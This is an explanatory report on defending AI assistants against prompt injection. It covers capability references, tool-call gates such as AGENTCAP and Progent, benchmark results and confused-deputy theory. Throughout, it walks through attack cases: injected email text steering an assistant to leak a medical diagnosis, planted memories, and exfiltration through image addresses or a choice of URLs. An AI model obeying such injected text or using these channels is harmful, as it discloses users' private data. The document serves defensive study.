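A capability can be revoked, which critics also denied. Alice creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a revoker, and gives Bob only the forwarder, which passes his messages to Carol as if he had direct access. When Alice triggers the revoker, the link to Carol disappears, and the forwarder stops working for Bob and anyone he shared it with. Habitat Chronicles describes variations in which the object in the middle permits only reading, expires at a set time or works once.

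### Maya's assistant rebuilt

On these principles, the software would start a new copy of Maya's assistant for each task, with no access to memory, mail or the web. Maya has the clinic's message open and asks the assistant to accept Thursday. Her request supplies three references:

- one that reads this message
- one that reads the stored entry about this appointment
- one that sends a single reply to the clinic

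The reply reference is a forwarder in front of her mail account. It accepts the text of a message, fills in the clinic's address itself and stops working after one use.

Suppose that injected text in the message tells the assistant to send her diagnosis to an outside mailbox, and the model tries to comply. It has no reference to the entry with the diagnosis, so it cannot look it up. It can write the attacker's address, but the reply reference has no recipient field, so the address would only appear as text in a message to the clinic. It cannot put data into a web address and open it, because it has no reference to the web. It cannot get the missing references from the attacker either, because an email delivers only text and the software accepts only references from its own table. The outside-address attack therefore fails regardless of how the attacker words it or how many times they try.

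This holds only if the references cover every way data can leave the app. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, the paper on the TACIT system, calls this requirement "capability completeness". Most of the leaks from ChatGPT went through images and links, which nobody had thought of as permissions. If Maya's app loads any image whose address the model writes, the model can send data out through a channel that her request did not supply. The app would have to show replies as plain text or require a reference for each image.

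The permitted-recipient attack fails here too, but only because Maya's request did not include the diagnosis. If the clinic had asked for the reason for her visit, the assistant would need the diagnosis entry as well as the reply reference, and the references would not control what it wrote. The planted-memory attack fails because the assistant can read the appointment entry but has no reference that lets it write to memory. A product that saves memories from finished chats in the background would also have to change, because that process has standing permission to write whatever it extracts.

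Parts of this design are already in commercial use. Varda (2025), in *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers*, announced a service in which one program starts another in a sandbox, a closed environment for running code, and passes it the interfaces it may use. Requests made through these interfaces normally go back to the parent program, which can supervise each one. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a similar arrangement for code written by a model, in which the code gets no credentials or unrestricted network access and reaches outside services only through connectors the developer supplies.

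Whether such a sandbox would protect Maya depends on how tightly its connectors restrict what the code can do. If a mail connector let the code choose any recipient, the code could again send mail to the attacker's address.

### Keeping the mail reader away from memory

The rebuilt assistant still has one weak point because the same model reads both the stranger's text and the stored entry. A designer can split the assistant into two programs so that the one reading mail never holds a reference to memory.

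| Part | References it holds | What it never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The clinic's message; a slot where it can write one date | Memory, or any outbound channel |
| Writer | The date in the slot; the appointment entry; the single-use reply to the clinic | The text of the clinic's message |

Withholding the reference is not enough. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program can access directly, from authority, which includes the effects it can cause through other programs. If the writer answered questions from the reader, the reader could learn what the appointment entry contains without permission to read memory. So the connection between the two must be narrow and run one way.

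Miller and Shapiro give code for such a connection, which they call a data diode. One program can write whole numbers into it and another can read them, but no data can flow back and no capability can pass in either direction. The date slot would work the same way. An attacker who completely controlled the reader could make it supply the wrong date, and Maya might miss her appointment, but a date contains no instructions that could make the writer do anything else.

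Tenable's attack on ChatGPT shows why the slot should not accept prose. The browsing model's written summary carried the attacker's instruction to the model that could see the user's memories. A date is enough to reschedule an appointment, but more is needed when the clinic sends two pages on how to prepare for a procedure and Maya wants advice that takes her medical history into account.

TACIT makes the split in a different place. A cloud-hosted model plans the work by writing programs but never sees the private data. The program receives files marked as classified in a sealed wrapper, and can apply to their contents only functions that have no access to files, the network or any other outside resource. To summarise a private document, the program passes the wrapper to a separate trusted model that has no tools, and the summary comes back sealed. If the program prints the summary, the user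 sees the contents but the planning model sees only asterisks. A compiler checks that the program follows these rules before it runs. It also rejects any program that tries to keep a reference to the file system beyond the block of code for which it was granted.

The researchers tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injections and added 11 requests in which the user tried to extract the secrets, for a total of 131 trials per model. They ran every trial with and without the wrapper.

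| Model | Wrapper | Leaks in 120 injection trials | Leaks in 11 malicious requests | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 0 | 2 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | On | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Off | 3 | 8 | 88.3% |

Only the injection trials resemble Maya's situation, and they provide little evidence that the wrapper prevents leaks, because Sonnet leaked nothing without it and MiniMax leaked only three times. The case for TACIT rests more on the compiler's rules, which apply to programs no one has tested. The trials are better evidence that the restrictions need not stop an assistant from working. Sonnet completed more tasks with the wrapper on, though the researchers suspect that its low score without the wrapper came partly from the test's time limits and from pausing to warn the user about injections.

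In simulated customer-service work, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote programs for TACIT than when they called tools in the usual way. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls.

The guarantee excludes some failures. A program could leak data one bit at a time by taking longer for one answer than for another. The compiler cannot control outside commands that the program starts, and the agent can still produce a wrong answer. If a task requires a model to read the private data, as summarising does, the user also needs a second model they trust with that data.

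### Who turns Maya's words into references

This protection begins only after something has created the right references. Habitat Chronicles explains how that could work for a word processor that starts with no access to any file. When the user picks a document in the "Open" dialog, the operating system opens that file and gives the program a reference to it. The dialog belongs to the operating system, so the program can't influence the choice, and the user opens the file as usual. Habitat Chronicles argues that asking for approval before each action would be worse, because people soon learn to answer "yes" without thinking.

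*The Structure of Authority* (2005) argues for tying permission to the request in this way because nobody can know the least authority a task needs until someone requests the task. If Maya opens the clinic's message and presses a reply button, her app has what it needs. An email can specify a different address for replies, which could undo the protection, so the app should take the clinic's address from her contacts and not from the message.

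A spoken request is harder to handle. If Maya says "tell the clinic Thursday is fine", some component has to decide which contact is the clinic and which entry is the appointment. To do that, it needs to search her contacts and the titles of her memories, which gives it wider access than the assistant it is setting up. If the component is a language model that has also read her inbox, an attacker's email could lead it to use a false address for the clinic. It would then create a valid reference to the attacker's mailbox, and the later steps, working as designed, would send Maya's message there. To prevent this, the component would have to choose the contact and the entry before any incoming mail enters its context, using only Maya's words and records that strangers cannot edit.

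*DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for agents that hand work to other agents, gives this job to a "trusted task adapter". The adapter converts the user's authorisation into an initial grant that specifies the task's purpose, the kinds of data involved, the permitted operations and destinations, and how far agents may pass the access on. Agents can narrow the grant when they delegate but not widen it. This limits what a persuaded agent can do, but the design still assumes that the adapter understood the user.

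Some requests do not give any adapter enough information. If Maya says "deal with my inbox", she names no recipients, and the software can only find out who needs an answer by reading what strangers have written. It could ask her to approve each recipient, but that brings back the prompts that people learn to accept without reading. Or it could let the assistant reply to anyone who has written to her, but that would include the attacker.

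## Permissions issued one tool call at a time: designs and test results

A developer with a working assistant may not want to rebuild it around references. It takes less work to leave the assistant and its tools as they are and add a gate, a program that examines each tool call before it runs. Researchers published several such gates in 2025 and 2026. They differ mainly in the method for determining whether a call is acceptable and in who writes the rules.

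### What common frameworks check

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects models to a payment service. The audit covered what happens after a model produces a tool call and before the tool runs.

LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the values the model supplied. LangChain usually checks the form of those values first, so it would reject a word where a number belongs, but not an attacker's account number in place of a merchant's. Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit the kinds of action available and use a restricted key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount or customer the model chose. By default, none of the three checks the values in a call against a policy that blocks any call no rule permits.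 Developers can add such a check, so Mellafe Zuvic describes a gap in the defaults and does not claim a vulnerability in any product.

Many ordinary services check only whether a user is entitled to the record named in a request. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) explains why this is not enough when a model makes the request. The model generates the values in the request from everything in its context, including retrieved text, so the user's right to a record is no evidence that the user asked for it.

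### ScopeGate: a fixed list of permitted values

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks each tool call in a fixed order. The policy must list the tool. Restricted values, such as an account or a web address, must be on an approved list. An amount of money must be a real number within a limit. For some actions, the application must also supply a key that prevents the action from running twice. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

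No language model takes part in the decision, and no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise, an injection that changed the payee could also add that payee to the approved list.

In a demonstration, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker, and ScopeGate refused the same call. ScopeGate also refused 48 hand-made attempts to bypass it with altered spellings, odd numbers and similar tricks. These attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount. Mellafe Zuvic then had a model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told it why each call was refused. All 29 of the model's unauthorised attempts failed. In a control test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

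The approved list in the payout tests had one entry, the merchant's own account. Maya writes to her clinic, her employer, her family and sometimes people she has never written to before. A list that covered all these recipients would let injected text choose any of them.

### AGENTCAP: a signed token for each call

AGENTCAP, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao published in November 2026, also considers what the agent has already done and where the values it uses came from. The model proposes a tool call and selects a purpose from a fixed set. A policy engine then decides whether to issue a capability token, and a separate gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the tool.

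The token records:

- its own identifier, the agent, the session, the time of issue and the expiry time
- the action, the resource, the stated purpose and the number of calls it covers
- the agent's trust score, the permissions it needed to hold first, and the groups of permissions it may not combine
- a reference to the entry in the audit log that explains the decision

The engine signs the token, so the agent cannot alter it. The gateway checks that the token is still valid, has calls left, and matches the requested action and resource, and that the right agent is presenting it.

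The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold, which it checks in this order:

1. The agent is not in a sandbox, where AGENTCAP puts agents after repeated suspicious behaviour.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Sensitive arguments (the values passed to the tool) have an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the stated purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
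6. The agent already holds tokens, from the same session, for any steps that must come first.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

The stated purpose gives little protection by itself, because a hijacked model can label a payment to the attacker as a bill payment. It does prevent the agent from using a token for a purpose other than the one it was issued for.

The third condition is the main defence against injected values. The policy's author marks the user's request and selected application data as trusted, marks free text from tools as untrusted, and lists the arguments that need protection, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao call "bound". AGENTCAP records which values each source supplied. It refuses a bound argument if its value appears only in untrusted content, but accepts it if the value also appears in the user's request.

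The seventh condition lets a policy author prevent an agent from holding two permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading customer records and contacting outsiders. A separate program checks the policy for such pairs before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the program confirmed that no agent could hold permissions for both sensitive data and outside communication. It also found two conflicting rules that prevented every agent from deleting a customer. Maya's assistant could not work under a strict rule of this kind, because it must read private data and send mail in the same session to answer the clinic.

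An agent can delegate its permission to another agent in the same session, but the new permission must be narrower. If the original token covers action *a* on resource *r*, with *b* calls left, expiry time *e* and *d* further delegations allowed, the new token must satisfy *a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*. The last condition limits the length of the delegation chain. The gateway checks every signature back to the original token. In controlled tests, it refused all nine attempts to widen delegated permissions or reuse them in another session.

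### A payment under AGENTCAP's rules

The banking policy has this rule for sending money:

| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Action and resource | Write to the account's transfers |
| Allowed purposes | Pay a bill; send a payment |
| Minimum trust score | 0.8 |
| Required first | A token for checking the balance |
| Lifetime and calls | 30 seconds; one call |
| Forbidden-combination group | Financial writes |
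| Bound argument | Recipient |

Suppose a user asks the agent to send $50 to a friend and gives the account number. The agent checks the balance and then requests the payment. The recipient appears in the user's request, so the engine issues a token for one transfer. If a note in an old transaction contains an instruction to pay a different account, the engine does not issue a token, because that account number appears only in untrusted text.

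The rule does not restrict the amount. If injected text changed the friend's $50 to $5,000, the call would still pass every condition, whereas ScopeGate's money limit might catch the change.

Some legitimate payments are also hard to tell from attacks. In one task from a benchmark used to test AGENTCAP, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file without naming the payee, so the agent has to get the name from the file. The policy's author can mark the file as trusted, but then a fraudulent bill will pass the check. Marking it as untrusted will make the engine refuse a payment the user wanted.

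The trust score could also let an attacker who failed to steal money block the user's own payments. By default, the score starts at 0.8, loses 30% of its value after each refusal or other anomaly, and rises by 1% of its distance from 1 after each normal action. One refused payment lowers it to 0.56, too low for this rule, and the agent would need 79 normal actions to qualify again. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 trust settings, and the legitimate request in each trial still succeeded, so a different policy may avoid this problem.

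### Results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on two public benchmarks. One of them, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. It originally paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases, and put the injected text where a stranger could realistically have written it. After each run, code checks the simulated accounts and messages to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), and the version used for AGENTCAP has 949.

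*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacks to make 1,054 test cases. Each case starts after the agent has fetched the injected text and tests only what the agent does next. Of the 62 attacks, 32 steal data. One tells the agent to email the user's medical records to an attacker, much like the outside-address attack on Maya. All 32 send the data to the attacker, so none tests a leak to a permitted recipient.

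| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AGENTCAP | Task success under attack, without → with | Change in task success with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | −2.0 points |

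AGENTCAP stopped most attacks with modest drawbacks, but the two zeros do not show that its policies had no gaps. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies in advance and kept them fixed during the evaluation. Some attacks on GPT-4o got past them, so GPT-5.4's perfect score probably depended partly on the model not attempting calls that the policies would have allowed.

The tests of AGENTCAP ran each condition once and did not include attackers who adapt to it. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that it is easy to build a weak defence against any one specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add adaptive attacks. The policy writers also had the benchmark's user tasks in front of them as they wrote the policies by hand. A real product would lack that advantage, because Maya can ask her assistant for anything.

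### Progent: a model writes the rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a new policy for each request. At first the model sees only the request and the list of tools, so injected text cannot influence the initial policy. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy allows only calls that the current policy already allows. If so, the change takes effect at once. Any other change needs someone's approval, so injected text that persuades the model to propose a wider policy cannot put that policy into effect by itself.

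On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user. With a careful human reviewer, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

Shi and colleagues left out two attacker goals that steer the user towards a different hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop such attacks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao included them when comparing Progent with AGENTCAP on GPT-4o, and found that the two systems let through about the same share of attacks. The travel agency in the original AgentDojo has 20 user tasks, so two goals make 40 cases, or 4.2% of the 949 attack cases. If nearly all of these attacks succeeded, they would account for most of the 5.09% that AGENTCAP let through.

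The systems differed more in how much legitimate work they allowed. With no attack, agents completed 78.35% of tasks under AGENTCAP and 68.04% under Progent. Under attack, the figures were 74.88% and 59.64%. Progent's model often wrote overly narrow rules that blocked unforeseen values. The comparison gave AGENTCAP an advantage, however, because people had written its policies in advance, while Progent's model wrote one for every request.

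In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent against an attacker who knew how it worked. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to run the agent and write the policies. A standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then disguised the malicious step as one the user had already authorised, so that the policy model might permit it. This attack succeeded in only 2.6% of cases, perhaps because the agent was less likely to follow the disguised instruction.

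Even without Progent, no attack succeeded in the simulated office, which includes email, so these results provide little evidence about an assistant like Maya's. Progent also reduced task success under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows, which they name as the next experiment.

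### What these gates leave open

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao divide the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o into three groups. In the first, the attacker wanted particular text in the agent's reply. In the second, the attacker chose an argument that the policy did not bind. In the third, the policy bound the argument, but the injected value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

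A better policy could fix the last two, but its author would have to find every argument and field that matters. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane tried to automate part of this work in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Their program examined 150 arguments from six outside connectors and missed 25.9% of those that determine whom or what a call affects. A gate also gives no protection against actions its rules don't cover. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), attackers requested such an action, and the call reached the tool in 38% of runs with GPT-4.1-mini and in all runs with GPT-4.1-nano.

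No policy for tool calls can fix the first group, because a reply is not a tool call. This gap may be minor for an agent that only makes payments, but a chatbot mostly produces replies. A reply can give Maya false information about her health, which she may act on, or leak her data through an image address, as ChatGPT's replies did.

A similar problem arises within a permitted tool call. A policy can bind the recipient of Maya's email to the clinic, but the model writes the body. Binding the body as well would not keep her diagnosis out of it, because AGENTCAP's check blocks values that come only from untrusted sources, and the diagnosis came from Maya.

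Ameur and colleagues tested their own gate, IntentFlow, which compares important tool-call arguments with the user's request and checks their source. In tests with 200 synthetic attacks, IntentFlow blocked all 134 that changed a recipient, file path or similar argument. Of the 32 attacks on content fields, such as an email's subject or a file's text, 24 succeeded.

The researchers also tested wrong values from trusted sources. In one example, a user asks to write to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A gate that checked only the source allowed all 50 such calls, while IntentFlow blocked them all. In both tests, IntentFlow was given a correct record of what the user wanted, which a real product would have to infer.

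Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave persistent memory to future work. In a planted-memory attack, the attacker's address reaches the later conversation as one of Maya's memories. The address passes the check if the policy treats memory as trusted, but if the policy treats memory as untrusted, the assistant cannot email Maya's sister at an address Maya asked it to remember. The policy could distinguish the two addresses only if the software reliably recorded where each memory came from. A rule against combining memory access with sending mail would also fail if the software adds memories to the context without a tool call.

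### Permissions that depend on source or purpose

AGENTCAP divides sources into trusted and untrusted. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes IntentCap, a system with a finer division. Each part of a permission must come from one of four sources. The user's request supplies the goal and the destinations, workflow instructions supply the procedure, and a tool's definition specifies how to call it. Files and tool results supply only data.

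In one example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report an issue in a named code repository. Text from the PDFs can go into the spreadsheets and the issue's description, but it cannot determine which repository receives the issue. This restriction applies whether an attacker planted the text or the agent misread a table heading. A language model proposes each permission and identifies the user's words that justify the destination. A checker that uses no language model then refuses any permission that lacks this support or exceeds what the user authorised.

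Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from AgentDojo, InjecAgent and two other benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. When they merged the four sources into one trusted category, the checker accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This supports keeping the sources separate, but replayed events do not show how often attacks would succeed against a working agent. Zheng and colleagues leave that measurement and adaptive attacks to later work.

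Under these rules, the clinic's email could supply the date in Maya's reply but not its recipient. Memory is not one of the four sources, so a designer would have to decide whether a stored entry counts as Maya's words or as data.

The permissions in *DelegateGuard*, from October 2026, cover kinds of data as well as destinations, so Maya's assistant could be allowed to send the clinic appointment details but not medical records. In five tests, an agent tried to send the wrong kind of data to an approved destination. DelegateGuard refused all five attempts, while a simple list of approved destinations allowed them all.

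This could stop the permitted-recipient attack if the message were labeled correctly. But in the adversarial tests, the agent labeled its own messages, so a hijacked agent could omit the labels.

In a longer test with Qwen2.5-7B, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked workflows to 9, and the agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks. All nine leaks occurred in code reviews, where the approved destination was a comment that outsiders could read. The paper proves that any gate that ignores message content has this limit. If a harmless message and a secret one have the same sender, purpose, labels and destination, such a gate must allow both or block both. If it allows both, anyone who can read that destination learns the secret.

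### Who writes the policy

| Design | Who writes the policy | Safeguard against a bad policy |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | The operator, by hand | No model output may enter it |
| AGENTCAP | The developer, by hand, for each application | A program looks for dangerous or conflicting rules |
| Progent | A language model, for each request; people can add fixed rules | Any expansion needs approval |
| IntentCap | A language model proposes each permission | A checker compares it with what the user authorised |
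| DelegateGuard | A trusted adapter, from templates for each kind of task | The user or an organisation's rules must confirm new outside destinations |

A small mistake in a policy can undo most of the protection. In one experiment, *DelegateGuard* left the gate unchanged but added one unnecessary outside destination to the permissions, and 30 of 45 attacks then succeeded.

Maya is unlikely to write rules herself, so the vendor would have to supply them for users with different contacts and habits. That is easier for a bank, whose AGENTCAP policy covers only 11 permissions, than for an assistant that gains tools whenever a user connects another app. A model can write rules for each request, but this violates ScopeGate's requirement that no model output enter the policy.

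Progent's first policy is a reasonable compromise because the model writes it before the agent reads anything from outside. Even with no later changes, it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. For Maya's request, such a policy could allow messages only to the clinic if the model had her contacts, but it would probably leave the message text unrestricted. In Shi and colleagues' example, the policy allows messages only to Alice but permits any text in the body.

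## Why an assistant with only the right permissions can still leak

A reference that can only send mail to the clinic limits who receives Maya's message, but the model still determines what the message contains. Rajani and colleagues showed in 2016 that capabilities inherently leave a gap of this kind. They gave what they believed was the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks, then found short programs that don't meet it even though no part of them ever holds a reference it has no right to use. Their proofs concern programs that overwrite data, as the compiler did at Tymshare, so applying them to leaks takes an extra step.

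### A test for confused deputies

The proofs use a very small programming language. Every stored item has an owner, and each piece of code runs with some party's authority. That authority determines which items the code may write to. The attacker can insert any code at one point in the program. The rest of the program is the deputy, which has more authority than the attacker.

The language comes in two versions. The access-control version checks authority when code writes to an item. The capability version checks earlier, when code computes or reads a value, and halts the program if that value is a reference that would let the code write to something outside its authority. Both versions stop the attacker from writing directly to a protected item.

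The attacker may still get the deputy to do it. Rajani and colleagues call a program free from confused-deputy attacks if, for every item the attacker would like to change, at least one of two conditions holds:

1. **No attacker control.** The item ends with the same value whatever code the attacker puts in the gap.
2. **Direct attacker write.** The attacker's code, running alone with only the attacker's authority, could have given the item that value.

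In symbols, let F(c, r) be the final value of item r when the attacker's code is c, and let A(c, r) be its final value when c runs without the deputy. Considering only runs that finish, the program passes if, for every c and every r of interest to the attacker,

F(c, r) = F(c′, r) for every c′, or F(c, r) = A(c″, r) for some c″.

The attacker cannot influence the item if the first condition holds, and does not need a deputy if the second holds.

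### One attack that capabilities stop and three that they don't

In the first example, the deputy is the compiler without its billing records. It reads a source program from one location and a reference to the output file from another, and the attacker supplies both. If the attacker names a protected file as the output, it controls what is written there, because different source programs compile to different results. It also could not have written to that file itself. Both conditions therefore fail, and the access-control version allows the attack. In the capability version, the attacker's code must produce a reference to the protected file before passing it on, and the program halts at that step. The attacker can pass on only references it could have used itself, so the second condition always holds.

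In the value attack, the deputy's code fixes the destination. The attacker can write to one item but not to a second, protected item, and the deputy copies the contents of the first into the second. If the attacker writes 42, the protected item ends up holding 42, and if the attacker writes 41, it ends up holding 41. The attacker could not have stored either number there alone, so the program fails the test. The capability version runs it anyway, because the attacker never handled a reference to the protected item. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, where a web server with proper access to a database passes a visitor's text to it.

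In the third example, implicit influence, the attacker has even less control and sets only one true-or-false value. The deputy writes 41 to the protected item if the value is true and 42 if it is false. Both numbers are in the deputy's own code, so the attacker chooses which one is written but supplies neither the data nor the destination.

The last example is the initial-heap attack, named after the memory a program starts with. A location that the attacker can write to already holds a reference to the protected item. The deputy may use that reference, but the attacker may not. The deputy reads the reference and uses it to store a value from a second location, which the attacker also controls. The attacker's 42 again ends up in the protected item.

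Designation is explicit in the compiler attack, because the attacker gives the deputy the reference. In the other three examples, the deputy already has the reference, in its code or in memory, and the attacker influences what the deputy writes with it. Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation.

Some capability researchers would not call those three programs confused deputies. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread that Mark Miller started, Alan Karp defines a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource someone else designated. That excludes the value attack, where the deputy's own code picks the resource. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller and colleagues claim only that capabilities rule out the common type of attack, in which someone designates a resource they are not supposed to access. The 2016 result does not contradict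 that claim. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems with several agents, uses a broader definition: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The permitted-recipient attack on Maya fits this definition but not Karp's, though it leaks her diagnosis whichever definition is used.

### The conditions under which capabilities are enough

According to Theorem 4 in the 2016 paper, the capability version is safe if neither the deputy's code nor the program's initial memory contains a reference to any item that the attacker wants to change but cannot write.

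In the proof, a deputy could get such a reference only from its own code, from memory or from the attacker. The two conditions rule out the first two sources. The language's checks rule out the third, because the attacker can never hold the reference and so cannot pass it on. The deputy therefore never has one, no one writes to those items, and the attacker cannot control their contents.

Rajani and colleagues say these restrictions are extremely strong and make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. The theorem protects an item by preventing the deputy from writing to it at all. Tymshare installed its compiler partly to write statistics to a protected file, and a compiler that met the conditions could not have done that. The conditions also exclude harmless programs, such as a deputy that always writes the number 1 to a protected item, whatever the attacker does. The condition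 on starting memory would be especially awkward for an assistant like Maya's, which begins every conversation with memory from earlier ones.

### Tracking where a value came from

Provenance tracking records the least trusted source that went into each value. The language checks this record before each write and blocks attacker-influenced data from entering a protected item. Provenance tracking builds on the access-control version and needs no capabilities.

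Simple tracking follows only what the program reads and copies. It stops the value attack because the 42 came from a location the attacker can write to, and the initial-heap attack because the reference itself came from such a location. It doesn't catch implicit influence, because 41 and 42 both came from the deputy's trusted code.

Full tracking also records whether the attacker influenced how the program reached its current point. When the program enters a branch because of a value the attacker set, everything it writes inside that branch counts as attacker-influenced. When it leaves the branch, the record goes back to what it was before. Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language, whatever the deputy's code or starting memory.

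| Attack | What the attacker controls | Capabilities | Tracking of copies | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The destination and the data | Stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Value attack | The data | Do not | Stops it | Stops it |
| Implicit influence | A choice between the deputy's own values | Do not | Does not | Stops it |
| Initial heap | The data; the reference was already in memory | Do not | Stops it | Stops it |

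Full tracking takes much more computation than the simple form, and both block some harmless programs. For example, capabilities allow a program to copy a value from a less trusted item to a more trusted one, but both forms of tracking halt it, even though its owner has every right to make the copy and an attacker can't exploit it.

Mark Miller raised the same trade-off about CaMeL, which labels data to bring provenance tracking to language models. In *Capabilities and prompt injection* (2025), a thread that Karp started, Miller said that CaMeL's "capabilities" sound like taint tracking, another name for provenance tracking. Miller thought it could be very valuable against a model that innocently writes exploitable code, but that a hard guarantee would need something like full information-flow control, which would also reject too much correct code.

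A system that labels its data still needs capabilities. According to *DelegateGuard*, a system can have confused deputies even when it has the label on a piece of data and the rules for its destination, because it also matters which agent holds the permission and how the agent got it.

### The same test for disclosure

None of these theorems covers leaks, because the 2016 model restricts only writing. Code in the model may read through any read reference it holds. To analyse Maya's assistant, the adaptation below replaces writing with disclosing. This adaptation is not in the paper by Rajani and colleagues, and their proofs do not cover it.

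An assistant is free from confused-deputy leaks if, for every private fact and every recipient, at least one of these conditions holds:

1. **No attacker control.** What the recipient learns about the fact from the assistant is the same whatever text the attacker writes.
2. **Direct attacker disclosure.** The attacker could have told the recipient as much without the assistant's help.

The second condition keeps harmless cases out. If an attacker's email gets the assistant to repeat something the attacker already knew, nothing has leaked.

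Suppose the clinic also asks in its email what medicines Maya takes. The assistant's memory has one entry that lists her medicines and the diagnosis they are for. To answer, the assistant needs one reference to that entry and another for replying to the clinic, and Maya's request justifies both. The email also contains an injected instruction to send the diagnosis.

The injected text makes the assistant send the clinic the diagnosis as well as the list of medicines, so the first condition fails. The attacker does not know the diagnosis, so the second fails too. A capability system would still allow both actions, because the assistant read an entry it was meant to read and wrote to the recipient it was meant to write to.

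Of the four examples, implicit influence is the closest match. The attacker only affects whether the diagnosis is sent to the clinic's address, and supplies neither the diagnosis nor the address. A source check like AGENTCAP's allows the message because the diagnosis came from Maya, just as 41 and 42 came from the deputy's own code.

Full tracking would catch the leak, but it would also block the message Maya wanted. In the small language, a tracker can identify where a branch begins and ends, but a language model has no such visible branches. Any word in its context may affect any word it writes, so once the model has read the clinic's email, a cautious tracker has to treat the entire reply as attacker-influenced, including "Thursday is fine".

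In the 2025 discussion *Is this a confused deputy?*, Karp came close to describing this case. In the example, Alice keeps a file of words for each letter of the alphabet, and Bob's service tells her which files to update. Karp's remedy is to give Bob a capability for each file he may name. Bob can then write to those files himself, so he has no need to trick Alice into doing it. Karp allowed one exception, when Alice is writing something Bob should not know. Maya's assistant is in Alice's position whenever it uses private memory to answer an email.

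The closest published counterpart to the disclosure test is robust declassification. To declassify information is to release a secret on purpose, which most useful systems have to do. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, call a system robust if attackers cannot affect what it releases or whether it releases it. An attacker who interferes with a robust system therefore learns no more than one who only watches.

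Myers and colleagues open with a one-line program that copies a secret into a public variable if a switch is on. An attacker who can set the switch decides whether the secret gets out, and one who can change the contents of the secret variable decides which secret gets out. Someone who sends Maya an email can influence both decisions. Myers and colleagues note that access control can prevent an attacker from declassifying something directly, while robustness also prevents the attacker from influencing someone else's declassification. They enforce robustness by checking a program's source code before it runs, but a language model has no source code of that kind.

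### How much a choice can reveal

Suppose Maya's assistant can't write free text to anyone, but may open any of 26 fixed web addresses on a site that an attacker can monitor. It has a separate capability for each address and can't add anything to the address. The assistant has permission to make every request it sends.

As in Schwartzman's attack, the assistant leaks data through its choice of address. With 26 addresses, the choice can carry up to log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per request. This is enough for one letter, so ten requests can spell a ten-letter word. Two requests can reveal a birthday, because they allow 26 × 26 = 676 combinations and a year has at most 366 days. Radware's addresses also covered the digits and the space, which makes 37 choices and about 5.2 bits per request.

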